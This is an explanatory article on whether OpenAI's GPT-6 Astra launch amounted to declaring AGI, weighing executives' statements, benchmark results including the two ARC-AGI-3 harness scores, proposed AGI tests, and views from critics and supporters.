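- AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.
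- "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," and calling Astra the first AGI model would be "reasonable", as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.
- In a few years people would date AGI to "about this time", and "I think it might be about this model," in a quotation from Wired that appears in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra*.
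- "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026).
- He would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web.

When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Axios quoted his closing words in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

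Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. He had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. If he was right in March, AGI did not arrive with Astra. TechSpot thought he sounded both times like he was trying to sell more chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of the processors Nvidia is known for, and Brockman calls the company OpenAI's preferred compute partner.

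### Did OpenAI declare AGI?

OpenAI does not seem to have formally declared that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" but does not call it AGI. Brockman qualified his firmest statement with "for me personally" and avoided answering yes or no when a reporter asked about a declaration.

Some outlets reported it differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* begins by saying that OpenAI "declared the AGI era". Gizmodo more accurately described OpenAI as "not quite declaring AGI" while getting as close as it could. Readers' confusion is understandable, because Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at an official briefing about its main product.

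OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with each other. In interviews published eight days before the launch, Mark Chen said the company was about 80 percent of the way to AGI. Pachocki's essay about Astra, "An Alien Mind", puts a personal AGI for everyone last in OpenAI's plans, after an AI researcher and faster scientific progress, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI probably had no settled position, since its chief scientist and its president said different things.

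This vagueness could have caused a legal dispute a few months earlier. Under the October 2025 agreement, limits on Microsoft's use of computing power applied "prior to AGI being declared". Microsoft could have argued that "Welcome to the AGI era" was a declaration that ended the limits. OpenAI could have replied that Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Brockman would presumably have been more careful, though, if a contract had depended on his wording.

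OpenAI doesn't seem to have gone further by the start of December.

### The evidence at the launch

OpenAI gave most prominence to three scores: 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3; and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Brockman put more weight on Astra's ability to operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Earlier agents needed a "connector", code written for each program they used, and many programs don't have one. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra is "almost this universal connector".

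It is reasonable to call a model general if it can open any program, because it can then at least attempt any job people do on a computer. But Astra often fails at these jobs. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, even with credit for partly finished tasks. OpenAI's own table also shows rivals scoring higher than Astra on some broad tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
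|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

In the last row, which combines many tests, Astra scores almost the same as the model it replaced. Someone who thinks Astra is AGI because of its overall ability should therefore say the same of Fable 5.1, and probably of GPT-5.6 Sol. Any argument that Astra is the first AGI has to rest on particular abilities, such as computer use or learning unfamiliar games. OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of paid work, so the results don't show that Astra meets the Charter definition.

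Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed after publication, according to The Next Web. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, saying that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing.

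A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, and the published post gave 99.9. The change probably didn't involve a new run, because both figures match runs that the test's owner later published, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any setting. The difference hardly affects anyone's view of Astra, but it would determine whether Astra passed under a contract that required 99 percent.

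### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, is the best case to examine closely because an outside foundation, ARC Prize, ran the test and published the details. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on games that the foundation keeps private. The foundation tested Astra in two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before acting.

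| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

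The harnesses differ in what information they carry over from one move to the next. Suppose Astra works out on its 30th move that a blue switch lengthens an arm by two squares. In the standard harness, that discovery carries over only if Astra writes it in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to save the model's hidden reasoning and return it with the next request. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter also condenses the earlier part.

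Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

Both scores are useful, but the standard harness is the right one for comparing models because it tests every company's model the same way. Many readers saw Astra's 99.9 percent next to 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra got 62.7 percent. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage made this mismatched comparison. OpenAI mentioned the harness behind the 99.9 percent score only in a footnote, which says it "changes two settings to better match real-world performance".

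The adapter is arguably better for comparing Astra with people. The human players had no notebook, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Any developer can use the same memory features, so the 99.9 percent score also reflects what a customer can get. But Astra didn't solve the games in the standard harness, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do.

### Better than which people?

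With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so it excludes those who gave up. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but it acknowledges that Astra surpassed people on this measure.

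The foundation's statement that people can solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. TechRepublic reports that the average human tester scored 48 percent. If that figure uses the same scoring as Astra's, Astra beat the average tester even in the standard harness.

Astra needed fewer moves than people did, but it cost at least seven times as much per game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people and gives the total number of games as 135. Even if the hidden set had included all of them, the run that scored 99.9 percent would have cost about $139 per game. A person who finished a game earned about $18 for it, including a $5 bonus.

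ARC Prize concluded that Astra was "a noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It had said when it released the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. Its reason is that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

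Another reason for caution is that an older model can get the same score with enough help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 percent in the standard harness, reached 99.95 percent with the company's software. The vendor produced this result itself, on 25 games that were probably the public ones. Its software let Opus 5 write and run programs and search a log of its moves, which is more help than OpenAI's adapter gives. Astra still looks like the better learner, but anyone who treats a score of 99.9 percent as proof of AGI, whatever the harness, would have to count Opus 5 as AGI too.

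### The AGI Society's list of tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and states that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

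The table covers some of the tests on the society's list. For the first two, the society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models. The other entries come from the society's summary and the results OpenAI published at launch.

| Proposed test | What the system must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Converse like a person | Earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Earlier GPT models only |
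| Coffee Test (Wozniak) | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | No robot test at launch |
| Robot Student Test | Take university classes and earn a degree | Exam-style questions, but no degree |
| Employment Test (Nilsson) | Do the jobs people are paid to do | Separate tasks, but no whole jobs |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Do at least eight of ten demanding tasks | Some evidence for one, converting proofs |

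The evidence for the last row comes from a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI announced it within days of the launch. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Because the Charter uses the plural "systems", OpenAI could arguably count both models together, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra.

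Most of the gaps in the table are tests that nobody has reported running on Astra, so they don't show that it would fail, and it could probably pass some of them. But a claim of broad ability needs evidence from a broad range of tests, and most of the existing evidence concerns mathematics, software and puzzles.

### Objections to the claim

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". In a passage that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, however, Marcus called Astra "pretty impressive" and was pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he has recommended for years. ARC Prize had found that Astra recorded the rules of games in a compact notation of its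 own.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to reason and adapt in new situations. His prediction is plausible because current models have uneven abilities, but he gave no example from Astra. Such an example would refute the claim that Astra is AGI only if AGI must match people at everything.

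Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against, so AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". If she is right, neither Brockman nor his critics can show whether Astra is AGI.

Others objected to making the announcement at all. Siegler, a technology writer, called it flippant and thought it would add to the public backlash against AI, because people would hear that everything had changed but see no difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* says Brockman "may well be right" but notes that he made the claim shortly before a planned share listing, when it had financial value.

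### The case for accepting it

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, accepted the claim. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. It described four stages of AGI and expected the first, "competent AGI", between 2026 and 2030. A system at that stage works within one domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, and detects gaps in its knowledge.

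Forrester judged that Astra had reached the first stage. It found tool-building clearly present, because Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. Learning barely qualified, because Astra loses what it has learned when a session ends. Forrester called collaboration "the thin leg" because models can't reliably clarify a goal by asking questions and don't adapt to a colleague over months.

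To its credit, Forrester published its criteria 13 months before applying them, which Brockman and Huang did not do. But the criteria for its first stage are much easier to meet than most definitions of AGI. A system that needs close supervision in a single domain is neither "highly autonomous" nor obviously general. Forrester also conflated two experiments. It says Astra wrote the libraries in the run that scored 62.7 percent, but ARC Prize observed Astra writing them in a third harness, which let it run code. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts in the Strands experiment, so it would seem to meet the same criterion.

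Forrester accuses critics of moving the goalposts. It says Marcus co-wrote the psychometric definition with Hendrycks, then switched to the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, some of which sound more like tests of superintelligence. The point about difficulty is fair, but Marcus made the bet in December 2024, before the psychometric definition and long before Astra, so he didn't invent a harder test in response to the launch.

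### Was it a clean event?

Nobody had set a criterion in advance that bound OpenAI. The company's Charter had defined AGI eight years earlier, but Brockman did not apply that definition, and reporters used different ones. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote that the company once meant a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. TechRepublic followed the Charter in saying "most" economically valuable work rather than all. Astra could meet one of these definitions and fail another.

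Independent evaluators largely agreed on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results but disagreed on whether it is AGI. The only discrepancy in the results was small. François Chollet posted 66 percent for the standard harness, while his foundation's table lists 62.7 percent. Forrester looked at the results and said Astra is AGI, Walsh said he would be amazed if it were, and ARC Prize declined to make the claim.

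Unlike the launch, the claimed arrival of AGI has no single date. Huang's statements point to both March and September. Brockman allowed that either the model before Astra or the one after it might be the first AGI. Reports also disagree about the date of the briefing, which Forlini places on Thursday 3 September and The Next Web on the day before.

There was also no judge whom everyone accepted, and Brockman left the decision to each reader. This did little harm in September because no known payment depended on the answer. If Amazon's redacted milestone concerns AGI, Amazon and OpenAI will need a better way to decide whether it has been met.

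### The five questions

The five questions about the judge have different answers for Brockman, for Forrester and for ARC Prize, which judged only the test.

| Question | Brockman: "we're there" | Forrester: "competent AGI" | ARC Prize: test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criterion? | He stated none | Forrester, in August 2025 | ARC Prize, before testing Astra |
| Who gains from the verdict? | OpenAI, which is preparing to list its shares | Forrester, which sells advice about AI | ARC Prize has a professional interest in its test |
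| Who certifies the result? | Brockman for himself, readers for themselves | Forrester's own analysts | ARC Prize |
| Who can check or appeal? | Nobody can check it without a criterion | Readers can compare Astra with the definition, but can't appeal | Outsiders can read the testing code, but can't see the hidden games |
| Who may revise the criterion? | Brockman, without telling anyone | Forrester | ARC Prize, which publishes its testing policy |

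ARC Prize did best, partly because it answered the narrowest question. It also openly changed its rules because of Astra and will now publish scores from both harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains how the two differ. A company with a financial stake in the score could still object that the second harness became official only when a model did well in it.

Brockman has no published rule to revise, so he could withdraw his claim more easily. Altman had already taken back his earlier remark to Forbes by calling it "a spiritual statement", according to TechYes. Brockman called AGI a "spiritual concept" at the launch.
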